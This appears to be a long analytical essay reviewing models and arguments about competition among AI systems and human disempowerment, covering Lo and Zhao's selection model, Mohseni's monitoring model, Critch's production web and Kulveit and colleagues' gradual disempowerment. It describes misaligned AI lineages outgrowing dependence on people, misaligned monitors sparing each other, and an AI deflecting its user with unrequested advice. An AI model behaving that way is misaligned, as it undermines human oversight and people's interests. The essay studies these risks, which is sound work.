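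In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves m successors and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c). If every cycle were normal, aligned lineages would steadily shrink as a share of the population. But instances of one lineage share the same software and often the same hardware, so a single failure can hit them all. Such a shock occurs in each cycle with probability p. After a shock, each instance leaves A successors through its lineage's own repairs, plus H more if people restore it. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help to aligned instances.

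If f is the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned, its long-run growth rate is

p log[A + (1 − s)H + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)].

The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle. A lineage that loses everything once can't make up for it by having grown quickly before. Whenever people restore aligned instances more often than others, so that s is above one half, the growth rate is highest at

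f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1),

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. The term p/c is the value of alignment as insurance against a shock. The next term subtracts the help that people give to self-directed instances by mistake, and the last subtracts what the lineage can repair by itself.

In Lo and Zhao's example, a shock comes in 2 percent of cycles and helping people takes 10 percent of an instance's resources. If people never make a mistake and the lineage can't repair itself, it does best when 20 percent of its instances help people. Over 100 cycles with two shocks, a fully self-directed lineage dies out at the first shock. A fully aligned lineage survives both, but it grows so slowly in normal cycles that a lineage with 20 percent of its instances aligned ends up about 170 times larger. Selection preserves some helpfulness even though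 no instance intends to be kind.

The advantage is fragile, however. If people direct their help correctly 95 percent of the time, the favoured share falls from 20 percent to about 15. If the lineage can also repair itself a tenth as well as people can, it falls below 4 percent. Selection favours some alignment only while

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p],

which is the same as requiring that

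A/H < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

In the example, people have to be right more than 85.5 percent of the time even if the lineage can't repair itself at all. Once its own repairs are about a fifth as effective as human help, selection favours no alignment, however accurate people are.

People can do much better if they also reward helpful instances in normal cycles. If 95 percent of their judgements are correct, a reward worth a little over 11 percent of an instance's normal growth makes up for what the instance loses by helping, and selection favours a fully aligned lineage. Heylighen's usefulness fits into the model roughly here, because customers who pay for good service make helping them profitable. But customers may not pay for benefits that go mainly to others, such as public health, so selection for usefulness to customers need not produce AI that is good for everyone.

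### How could the advantage disappear?

Lo and Zhao identify two ways in which AI could become less dependent on human help, one of which is to put resources into repairing itself. With 95 percent accuracy and a 10 percent cost of helping, each unit of resources used to help people yields 9H units of protection after a shock. If better technology lets an AI lineage get more protection by using that unit on itself, selection switches completely from favoring help for people to favoring self-repair. Because the switch is abrupt, the AI's earlier behavior might give people little warning.

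The AI population could also outgrow people's capacity to repair it, even if its own technology never improved. Suppose total human help is fixed, and a lineage's own repairs are at first only 1 percent as effective as the help each instance gets from people. Each doubling of the AI population then halves the human help per instance. At 95 percent accuracy, selection stops favouring alignment after four doublings. Alignment eventually disappears for good if AI can keep growing without people. Otherwise, later shocks may shrink the population and make helping worthwhile again.

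Another problem is that people can free-ride. Checking which AI systems deserve help takes effort, while everyone may benefit from the good behaviour it encourages. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check and those who help indiscriminately. If checkers are right 95 percent of the time and everyone else is right half the time, checkers must make up about 79 percent of the population in the example before selection favours any alignment. If the benefits go equally to everyone, checkers do worse than the others because only they make the effort, and their numbers fall.

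The model treats checking as an inherited human trait, so it would take generations to disappear. In reality it could disappear much faster, since a customer who finds checking tedious can stop at any time. But governments could change the result by paying inspectors out of taxes, as they do for food and aircraft.

Even if selection favours some alignment, that may not be enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow, that self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common. A larger human population can restore more AI after shocks, so helping people becomes more profitable as the population grows and less profitable as it shrinks. A decline can therefore lead to further decline. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when the shocks came, people reached the safer path within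 ten human generations 52 percent of the time. Frequent early shocks helped them by slowing the growth of AI.

In the model, AI that can't repair itself at all is much less dangerous. If it drives the human population down, fewer people are left to restore it, and the next shocks reduce its own numbers until people can recover. This protection comes from the AI's dependence on people, so it works even when AI provides less help than people need.

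### How much can the model tell us?

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody knows how often entire AI lineages will fail, or how well people could tell helpful systems from others. Even the favoured share of 20 percent depends partly on how long a cycle lasts, because p and c are measured per cycle.

The model also assumes that instances of the same lineage act independently, which lets a lineage divide itself between helping people and growing. But copies of one AI model may all make the same choice, in which case the best policy is nearly always to help people every time or never. With the same 2 percent risk, 10 percent cost and perfect human accuracy, Lo and Zhao's formula for this case favours full alignment only while the lineage's own repairs are less than about 0.6 percent as effective as human help. Coordinated copies would therefore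 be more helpful at first, but would stop helping much sooner.

Most of the results also assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to what selection favours. Lo and Zhao test this for a population that people have bred for alignment and then stopped controlling. In their three cases, with 50 AI generations in each human generation, at least 87 percent of AI behaviour is still aligned after one human generation, although selection eventually favours only 20 to 48 percent. The population typically takes 12 to 45 human generations to get close to that level. People could mistake such a slow decline for stability, but they would also have time to respond.

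Companies and governments make many of the decisions that the model attributes to selection, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge. The model also leaves out AI systems that foresee selection and change their behaviour in advance, as Bostrom's uploads might. These simplifications make it easier to see how dependence could favour helpfulness, but the model can't show that today's AI systems are evolving this way.

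### Would AI go on needing people?

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats the same dependence as a bargain in which people and AI divide a stock of resources. AI that doesn't care about people gives them a share only in return for what they contribute. If AI could produce 40 percent as much without people as with them, it would gain from cooperating as long as people took less than 60 percent of the resources. If it could produce 95 percent as much alone, the limit would be 5 percent.

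Mohseni shows that competition among AI systems for human partners would raise the share of resources they offer, but only up to the same limit. With AI at 95 percent independence, even a thousand competing systems would offer no more than 5 percent. If people needed 10 percent to live as well as they did before AI, trade alone could no longer protect them.

Competition between people weakens their bargaining position further. If AI needs something that any of several groups can supply, those groups will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. The copies of Hanson's lawyer had the same problem. People who jointly control something scarce, such as the supply of computer chips, can hold out for more, but the benefit may not reach anyone else.

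Mohseni then models competition between varieties of AI. Suppose an aligned variety leaves 10 percent of its resources to people and a misaligned one leaves nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 15 percent of their resources, the average penalty is 7.5 percent. That is less than the 10 percent aligned systems give up, so misaligned systems still grow faster and spread. If the monitors take 30 percent, the average penalty rises to 15 percent and misaligned systems die out. Mohseni also counts losing customers as a penalty for a bad system, so Heylighen's selection for usefulness could supply part of the penalty.

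If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, the misaligned monitors catch no misaligned systems. In this example, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than a third of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population.

Selection also ends the partnership sooner. Mohseni imagines a path along which AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. People fall below their previous standard of living at an earlier point on this path if varieties of AI compete than if the mix of varieties stays fixed, and earlier still if selection is faster. This happens because varieties that give less away have more to grow with.

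Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted a long time, including those between people and domestic animals. But Mohseni points out that most of America's horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. When the stronger partner still keeps the weaker one, it usually controls the weaker one's reproduction, so people kept by artificial intelligence would be in the position of a domesticated species.

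Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. If people keep finding new tasks that AI needs them to do, the partnership could continue. AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people would also have little reason to harm them. The bad outcome therefore requires AI that can manage without people and wants the land, energy or materials they use.

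### How much do the models support Bostrom?

Both models support Bostrom's claim that competition can eliminate a habit that puts people at a disadvantage, even if no one wants it gone. They also support his remedy. Mohseni's penalty works like the tax that kept pianists and full-time workers growing at the same rate, and both fail if they are too small or some competitors escape them. Lo and Zhao add that selection might preserve helpful behaviour without a government if AI depends on people and people reward the right systems, a possibility Bostrom's outline doesn't include.

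Neither model includes consciousness. Lo and Zhao measure success by whether the human population survives, and Mohseni by whether people live as well as before. If people died out and conscious AIs went on to have wonderful lives, that would be a failure by both measures, although Bostrom might not consider it one. The models therefore support his account of competition more than his account of what we would lose.

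Both models also assume that an AI that helps people must keep spending resources on them throughout the competition. Christiano's patient agents would instead put off helping anyone until growth ended. An upload could wait as a saved file, which would take almost no resources to store. But biological humans need food every day, so any AI that wanted them to survive would have to start helping immediately.

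## How much of the multipolar trap argument was already there?

Many people now encounter Bostrom's worry as an argument about multipolar traps. A multipolar world has several competing powers and no singleton. In a multipolar trap, each competitor gives up something they all value because any competitor that keeps it loses.

Suppose two uploaded lawyers compete in the same market, and both play the piano in the evenings. Each pair of numbers below measures how well things go for the first lawyer and then for her rival, each judged by her own standards.

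| | Rival keeps the piano | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer keeps the piano** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lawyer drops it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If her rival still plays the piano, the lawyer can take some of the rival's clients by working evenings instead of playing, and gets 4 instead of 3. If her rival has already stopped, the lawyer wins some clients back by stopping too, and gets 2 instead of 1. She does better by dropping the piano whatever her rival does, and the same is true for her rival. They both end up with 2, although they could both have had 3.

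The trap is a prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists have studied since 1950. Bostrom and the writers who followed him applied it to the question of which minds and values will survive.

### Does anyone have to choose?

In Bostrom's evolutionary argument, the same result can come about without anyone making a choice. The table can illustrate this if its numbers now represent how many copies each upload leaves, and if uploads compete in random pairs and never change their habits. If 99 percent of them play the piano at the start, those who don't play are a majority after 15 generations. After 24 generations, they have replaced nearly all the pianists, who now make up less than 1 percent of uploads.

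The two processes differ in how people could stop them. The lawyers in the trap both prefer 3 to 2, so they would both sign an enforceable agreement to keep their evenings free. A fitness-maximizer who cares only about her market share has no reason to sign, because she and an equally good rival would split the market evenly with or without the agreement, and signing would take away her chance to get ahead. Selection removes the people who would want to escape it, while people caught in a trap may go on wanting to escape for centuries.

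Bostrom connected the two processes when he wrote that societies might cut back on worthwhile activities because they expected to lose to less scrupulous rivals otherwise. Their members would then be choosing under pressure, like the lawyers. He also wrote that in a long struggle over resources, some eudaemonic agents might survive only by permanently suppressing their inclinations. They would be in the bottom right of the table because they would still want to play but never do it. His argument that nobody would pay to preserve the eudaemonic type is the same dilemma with a million players. The 2004 paper therefore contains the trap, but it doesn't name it and describes it in scattered remarks that support the evolutionary argument.

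### How did the argument reach a wider audience?

Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, quotes both of Bostrom's scenarios and credits him. The essay begins with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself. He repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, they had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

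Sotala thinks constraints similarly keep human minds in their present shape, since people can't edit their desires, merge with one another or copy their best workers. As technology removes these limits, people will be tempted to discard whatever they no longer need, and anyone who refuses will lose to someone who doesn't. Unlike Spiegelman's RNA, these people can choose, so the essay already combines selection with choice under pressure. The experiment exaggerates the danger, though, because Spiegelman supplied the RNA with everything it needed. An upload has to earn the money for her hardware, so selection will preserve whatever her customers pay for.

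Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the argument in a book about AI. One chapter is about what would happen if no single AI became dominant. *Superintelligence 18* lists the chapter's points, including outsourcing, the possible loss of consciousness and the warning that evolution does not necessarily bring progress. The book repeats the 2004 passage on the uninhabited society almost word for word, then adds that such a society would be a "Disneyland without children".

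The chapter also has more about people who never upload. Bostrom imagines that most of them might live idly on tiny savings or state support, unable to afford the anti-ageing medicine and other advanced technology around them. According to the reading guide, this is unlikely, and biological humans should do quite well if they own some investments, keep most of their property and don't multiply too fast.

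### What did Alexander add?

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander 2014) took the argument to a much larger audience and drew openly on Bostrom. One version of the essay opens by listing Alexander's reading that month: *Superintelligence*, a poem by Allen Ginsberg and an essay by the philosopher Nick Land. Alexander later quotes Bostrom on copying and on the loss of consciousness. He also describes Hanson's competition among uploads as a nightmare, while noting that Hanson doesn't see it that way.

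Moloch is an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, and Ginsberg used the name for whatever makes modern civilization cruel. Alexander uses it for competition that nobody controls. He gives fourteen examples, including arms races, cancer and parents who take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools. Typically, someone gains an advantage by sacrificing something valuable, and others must do the same or disappear. In the end nobody has an advantage and the valuable thing is gone.

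Some of his examples involve choice and others selection, and he rarely separates them. The parents choose to take second jobs. In an example of selection, rats on an island make art until their population reaches the limit of the food supply. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, fewer of its members die, and after some generations no rat makes art.

The most original part of the essay explains why the world isn't already much worse. Alexander finds four restraints on competition:

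- There may be more resources than competitors can use.
- Some sacrifices don't pay, since a slave owner who starves his workers gets less work out of them.
- Companies and politicians often win by giving people what they want.
- People can coordinate through laws, customs and friendships.

He expects technology to weaken these restraints. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to offer wages that attract workers and sell coffee that customers like. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the owner no longer needs to please the workers, who may then be too poor to matter as customers either. Bostrom had explained why human incomes have temporarily risen above subsistence, but he had no similar explanation for ordinary business and politics.

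Alexander is also more confident than Bostrom, who recommended agnosticism about where competition leads. Alexander expects traps to destroy all human values unless something extraordinary prevents it. His examples don't justify the extra confidence, because he chose cases in which competition had done harm, and we can't learn from them how often it does.

The essay in turn soon influenced the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. *Moloch*, a response by a researcher there, praised the essay and said that the institute might do some research on the idea.

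### Can an economy run without people?

Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) grew out of his review of Hanson's book on uploads, and he says Land inspired it. He keeps Hanson's fast-growing economy but removes the human-like minds. In his example, a company that makes car batteries replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines. An automated fund buys its shares, and its customers become automated companies that need batteries for their trucks. If this happened everywhere, the economy could grow, and even settle space, without serving anyone.

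This is Bostrom's uninhabited society, but nobody has uploaded a mind or sold parts of one. Companies compete instead of minds, and even the customers are machines. In Alexander's simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to mine steel. The two could keep trading and expanding forever.

Alexander doubts that such a loop would form except by accident. Companies begin by selling to people, or to other companies that do, and people ultimately own the shares. But he worries that small errors could compound along a chain of companies. If each of a hundred companies served the next with 99 percent accuracy, only 37 percent of the original purpose would remain at the end. He doesn't predict this future, because he expects a superintelligent AI to emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around such machines.

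The AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested why the loop might form without an accident. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), automated companies make decisions faster than people can, so they prefer to trade with one another and gradually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. For a long time people enjoy cheap goods, and those who lose their jobs get generous pensions. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are harmful, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water or oxygen that people need to live.

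Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version managers lose their jobs before engineers, in another they lose them after, and in a third the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Each version ends the same way because competitive pressure pushes it in the same direction. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues even if different people or machines carry out the steps. The retellings make the idea clear, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because Critch chose how each one ends.

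*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies, uses the production web as an example of harm for which nobody is mainly responsible. It compares the production web to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. People reversed that damage, but they might not be able to reverse the damage done by a production web.

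A commenter on Critch's original post asked why companies that served their shareholders would lose, since they could automate fully, join the web, produce as efficiently as anyone and then give their shareholders the proceeds. Critch replied that companies that aim only to acquire more tend to outcompete those with a different ultimate aim. The commenter's companies resemble Christiano's patient agents and face the same limit, because their shareholders need food in the meantime.

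Critch cites *Ascended Economy?* and, more tentatively, *Meditations on Moloch* as earlier work, but not Bostrom's 2004 paper. Critch and Russell cite *Superintelligence* only in a general list of works on the risks of superintelligent machines. Citations therefore link Bostrom to Critch through Alexander, but they don't show that Critch took any particular idea from the 2004 paper. Critch's story also ends differently, with people dying, which would be a disaster for them whether or not the machines were conscious.

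### How do the remedies compare?

Alexander's proposed remedy is a superintelligent machine that shares human values and can protect them from competition everywhere, as a gardener protects plants. He hopes people will build one. Bostrom's 2004 paper had already listed a "benevolent and overwhelmingly powerful superintelligent machine" among the possible forms of a singleton.

Like Bostrom, he rejects smaller gardens because less restrained neighbours would outcompete them. He also considers a monarch, who might not have to compete because he has already won. Some readers objected that real kings constantly compete for the support of generals and officials. A singleton could have the same problem.

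Critch recommends that developers give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and that societies reduce competitive pressure by finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. These recommendations closely resemble Bostrom's two options, except that Critch doesn't treat prevention as only a supporting measure.

Critch and Russell hope for regulators who plan ahead and coordinate. They compare algorithms to food. A little lead in each meal can slowly damage people's mental health, but no customer could detect it, so a public agency has to test for it. Critch also supports a proposal for regulators to compete in finding ways to control AI, so that competition would benefit people.

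Neither suggestion avoids Bostrom's problem of selection between countries. In one version of the production web, countries with strict rules must relax them or fall behind. Critch's institutions would therefore have to cover every serious competitor. If they did, they might together amount to a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

### How often do people escape?

The two lawyers might behave differently if they expected to meet again. Suppose each keeps playing the piano as long as the other does, but stops for good if the other ever stops. A lawyer who stops then gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, while one who keeps playing gets 3 each time. She does at least as well by playing if the chance of another round is one half or more.

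Customs can work in a similar way. One reader of *Meditations on Moloch* suggested that scientists could raise standards without waiting for everyone else to change, by praising colleagues who are a little stricter than average and criticizing those who are laxer. This works best in small groups whose members know one another. It would be harder among thousands of uploads, with new copies arriving every day and no single competitor able to punish the rest.

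*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that kindness can win if people are only 95 percent selfish. If this means that people care about others' gains a twentieth as much as their own, that isn't enough to stop the lawyers from dropping the piano. Dropping it gains a lawyer 1 and costs her rival 2, so she would keep it only if she cared about her rival at least half as much as herself. But a little kindness can be enough when the harm falls on many people. Suppose a fish farmer could save 300 by switching off a filter, which would cost each of a thousand neighbours 10. She counts the total harm of 10,000 as 500, which is more than she would save, so she leaves the filter on. Selection could still remove her kindness over time, unless being kind also brought her business.

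Competition sometimes produces cooperation, because cooperating can be a way of winning. In Alexander's own parable *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), the goddess shows the attractions of beehives, families and friendship to creatures made only to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Shulman's superorganisms also suggest that cooperation can win. But competition rewards cooperation only where it helps the cooperators compete, and the result may not be good for outsiders. Lawyers who agree not to work evenings also keep their fees high, and automated companies could cooperate against their customers or regulators.

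Other critics deny that competition is usually so strict. Kingdoms don't always expand until they collapse, and companies don't take every chance to poison their customers for profit. Suppose loyal clients make giving up the piano worth only 2.5 to a lawyer whose rival still plays. She then does best by playing if her rival plays and stopping if her rival stops. The two lawyers have escaped the dilemma, although they still need to trust each other.

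Alexander accepts that we now have this kind of freedom, but thinks it is temporary. He calls our era the "dream time", a name he borrows from Hanson, and compares it to the brief feast when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor. His reply is stronger for uploads than for people, because uploads can copy themselves until the spare resources are gone.

Competition can also fail to take over when children don't keep their parents' values. Alexander discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement that encourages very large families. If it began with 2 percent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, it would make up more than half of the population after three generations. But according to an article by the movement, 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, only 1.6 of each couple's eight children would stay, and the movement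 would shrink. Uploads would lose most of this protection, because copies begin with their originals' values.

Hanson's reply to Alexander's review of *The Age of Em* relies on the restraint that some sacrifices bring no competitive advantage. He argues that love, rest and wandering thoughts make people more productive. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, he again defended the lives of poor uploads, saying that their surroundings could be luxurious. Another reader answered that if luxury distracted uploads from work, those who cared about their surroundings would lose to those who didn't. The response was that surroundings can be luxurious without being very distracting. Hanson accepts much of the competitive process that Alexander describes, but he doubts that it would remove everything Alexander values, and the poverty that would remain troubles him less.

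### What has recent work changed?

A reliably enforced fine of more than 1 for dropping the piano would free the two lawyers from their trap. In Mohseni's 2026 model, enforcement can fail because the inspectors are competitors themselves. Alexander had made a similar point about governments and schools, whose members compete for jobs and status like everyone else. Lo and Zhao's 2026 model adds a restraint that isn't on Alexander's list, the dependence of AI systems on people who can restore them after disasters.

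AI might also make agreements easier to enforce. AI 2027, a forecast published in 2025, describes American and Chinese superintelligences jointly designing another AI whose overriding aim is to enforce a treaty between them, even if someone later orders or retrains it to do otherwise. Two parties that can inspect the enforcer's design are much better placed to make such an agreement than thousands of companies that can't. But if no serious competitor could escape the treaty, the AI enforcing it would be the centre of a singleton, and people would have to live under whatever terms the two sides had chosen.

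## How closely does gradual disempowerment match the earlier argument?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces them in each. The danger they describe requires no coup, no rogue machine and no scanned brain. Their argument consists of six claims:

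1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They influence them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's work and thought, an influence that is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
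4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends most on the second claim. If voting and shopping were enough to keep a society working for its people, replacing their labour would matter much less.

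### Why would a society need its people?

A company pays a lawyer because it needs her work, and other companies make pianos because workers like her have wages to spend. Pay for work makes up more than half of national income in most rich countries, so businesses have to please people both as workers and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to shrink labour's share of income. Shareholders would still have money to spend, but people who own nothing would have less and less influence over what the economy produces.

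Governments depend on people in a similar way. A state funded by taxes needs healthy, educated taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to countries funded by oil revenue, whose rulers can neglect the public.

Suppose a government neglects its schools, and its citizens' incomes fall by a fifth. If taxes on those incomes supply 90 percent of its revenue, it loses 18 percent of the total. If they supply only 10 percent and oil supplies the rest, it loses 2 percent. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing automated companies would similarly lose little, and if it had robot police, it would also have less to fear from protesters.

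Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build while the state needs them may survive after it stops needing them. But Norway still needs its workers, so we can't infer from it how long such institutions would survive in a country that needed hardly anyone.

Culture depends on people because songs, customs and beliefs have so far spread only through human minds. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die with them. AI can already write songs and arguments, and it could increasingly choose which ones to pass on. A belief might then spread widely even if it harmed the people who held it.

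This account of why societies serve people is the main thing missing from Bostrom's papers. Alexander had begun to supply it with his example of a coffee plantation. Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to whole societies and add that each system can undermine the others. People who lost their wages might turn to the state for support, but companies that profited from AI could use their money to influence the state and persuade voters that nothing was wrong.

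How much this matters depends on how strongly the systems affect one another. Suppose automation directly removes 10 percent of people's influence, and each percentage point lost causes the loss of another half a point elsewhere. The losses add up to 20 percent. If each point instead caused the loss of another 0.9 points, the total would be 100 percent, and people would have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect such effects but don't estimate their size.

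### How does it compare with a whimper?

In their section on related work, Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2002 description of a "whimper" in which "our potential or even our core values are eroded by evolutionary development". They also quote his 2014 description of a technologically brilliant civilization without consciousness. They don't cite the 2004 paper, where he developed the scenario. The quotations show that they knew the idea and thought it was related to theirs, but don't show that they derived their argument from it.

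| | Evolutionary whimper | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Who competes** | Uploads and other minds that can copy themselves, and the societies they form | Companies, states and other organizations that can replace people with AI |
| **What competition favours** | Minds that spend nothing on consciousness or enjoyment | Organizations that rely less on people |
| **What disappears** | Conscious beings whose lives go well | People's influence, and perhaps eventually people |
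| **How fast** | Possibly over a very long time, but much faster once minds can copy themselves | As fast as organizations replace people |
| **What would stop it** | A singleton that changes which types multiply | Limits and taxes on AI, stronger democratic institutions, and research on keeping whole societies aligned with people |

The two arguments are most alike in their use of outsourcing. Bostrom's upload outsources parts of her mind. Similarly, a company can buy AI to keep its accounts, then to write its letters, and finally to manage the business. Each purchase saves money, and rivals that refuse to buy lose customers. As in Alexander's automated economy, the result could be an uninhabited society even if no one outsources parts of their own mind.

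Organizations can't change as fast as a population of uploads that doubles every day, because they have to buy AI systems, test them and learn to rely on them. A co-author said on LessWrong that the paper is largely about what sustained technological unemployment would do to a society. He accepted that evidence of much faster change would be a good objection to the scenario.

The proposed remedies overlap. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing the revenue that AI produces, restricting what AI systems may own and requiring human oversight of important decisions. Bostrom's singleton would also have used taxes, and could have restricted the ownership rights of non-eudaemonic agents. Kulveit and colleagues don't call for a singleton, but they face the problem that led him to propose one, because a country that keeps people in important jobs may fall behind a country that replaces them.

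### Can people be rich and powerless?

Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment relative when people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, even if they live better than ever. They call it absolute when people can no longer secure what they need.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages, and AI then makes it ten times larger. If wages fall to 12 percent of output, workers receive 120 in total, twice as much as before. If wages fall to 3 percent, they receive 30, half as much as before. Workers as a group become poorer only if wages fall below 6 percent of output.

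These two kinds of loss closely match the two senses in which Bostrom's eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted, by falling behind or by dying out. When people fall behind while growing richer, Bostrom worries about the resources that others waste, while Kulveit and colleagues worry that people who depend on systems they can't influence have no protection if those systems stop providing for them. On their view, relative disempowerment is dangerous partly because it can become absolute.

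A loss of influence also has to be permanent to count as an existential disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to take them back. A company might let AI set all its prices and still be able to switch the system off. The paper therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and never have a realistic way to restore it. Even then, they might still have the formal right to vote or to dismiss managers, but using it would have no effect.

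The same paper represents human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and acknowledges that the number doesn't show how people share that influence. A score of 0.1 could mean that everyone has a little influence or that a few people have a great deal. A whimper is also irrevocable, but it is a loss of the things we value, regardless of who is in charge.

### What happened to the question of consciousness?

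The six claims don't depend on whether AI systems feel joy, misery or nothing, but for Bostrom, what they feel would make the difference between a disaster and a future that might be wonderful.

A galaxy of happy machines that ignored what people wanted would count as disempowerment but not as a whimper. Conversely, people might keep full control and use it to cover the planets with unconscious factories, because each country feared falling behind the others. Nearly everything that Bostrom hoped for would then be missing, even though AI had disempowered nobody.

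Under Bostrom's 2002 categories, a future in which people live on pensions from an automated economy would be something like a "crunch" for humanity if people could never develop any further. But he defined existential risk in terms of all intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI. Whether civilization as a whole had failed would therefore depend on whether the machines were conscious and, if so, what their lives were like.

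Leaving consciousness out has practical advantages. Nobody can reliably test an AI system for experiences, but economists can measure labour's share of income, and political scientists can study whether governments respond to voters. People who disagree about whether AI systems are conscious can still agree that they don't want to depend on a system that doesn't need them. But someone who cares equally about all conscious beings can't tell from the six claims whether the outcome would be bad, or how bad.

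### Why wouldn't aligned AI warn people?

One reader in the LessWrong discussion doubted the scenario was plausible if engineers learned to make AI that faithfully does what its user wants. A shareholder could ask such an AI what would happen if her company handed all its decisions to machines. If it told her she would lose control, she would vote against the plan. She would only be protecting her own power, so she wouldn't have to care about humanity or coordinate with anyone.

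One author called this a good objection, but feared that competition would still leave people with bad choices. He thought the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate a way out of a multipolar trap. If it were very hard, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". The two lawyers who gave up the piano were in that position, since better advice would have added nothing to what they already knew.

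Another participant imagined two teams of people and AI systems, where only the more powerful team will survive the week. One team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The first team wins, and its people are no longer in control. The reader who had raised the objection rightly asked why both teams couldn't survive, since the example assumes the kind of strict competition that laws and good defences are meant to prevent.

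A further reply is that an AI may not follow its user's wishes, because companies and governments develop and deploy most AI systems. Even a prime minister or chief executive has to serve the organization to keep the job. One of the authors imagined an AI telling its user that people are losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI then says it can't advise on destabilizing the government, and offers mental health advice instead.

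Even an AI that served one person faithfully might not save her. Another reader pointed out that people often want to avoid trouble or keep comforting beliefs, and an AI that respects those wishes may still leave her miserable. An AI that overrode them for her own good would be wiser, but she would no longer be in control.

Some people would presumably listen to good advice. One participant suggested that if only 1 percent did, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold without disappearing. This is a reasonable answer if each person only has to protect her own share, but it doesn't help where nearly everyone has to cooperate. For example, if half of all governments let their AI advisers negotiate a treaty on AI oversight and the other half refuse to take part, the race to cut corners continues.

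### Would everyone lose?

Another reader doubted that people would lose power completely in the way the paper describes, and thought power was more likely to end up with a few people or with more plainly misaligned AI systems. If AI-run companies pay their profits to shareholders, the shareholders can spend the money on art or on filling the world with happy lizards. For everyone to lose, the owners, the politicians and any dictators would all have to lose control of their wealth. The reader asked for a simple story in which each step was believable and the world ended up serving no human's values.

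The author who replied agreed with much of this. He said he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thought it made an AI takeover more likely. Another author questioned how sharp the distinction was, since people who focus on growth to avoid losing may behave much like people who want power. He asked whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab.

Most people would have little influence under rule by a few or in the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so the two might feel much the same to them. In Bostrom's terms, though, they could be very different. A future that reflects only the wishes of whoever owns the most powerful AI is one kind of shriek, whereas in a whimper nobody's wishes decide the outcome. The shriek might still contain many happy beings if the owners wanted them.

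### Would people put up with it?

Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), offers another account of slow disaster. She contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with accumulative ones, in which AI causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption. Each harm makes society less able to withstand the next, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

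Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with society breaking down. In Bostrom's whimper, society keeps getting richer, and in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it may go on working smoothly for somebody or something else. Repairing infrastructure and restoring trust would help to prevent a collapse, but they wouldn't necessarily help people in an efficient society that didn't need them.

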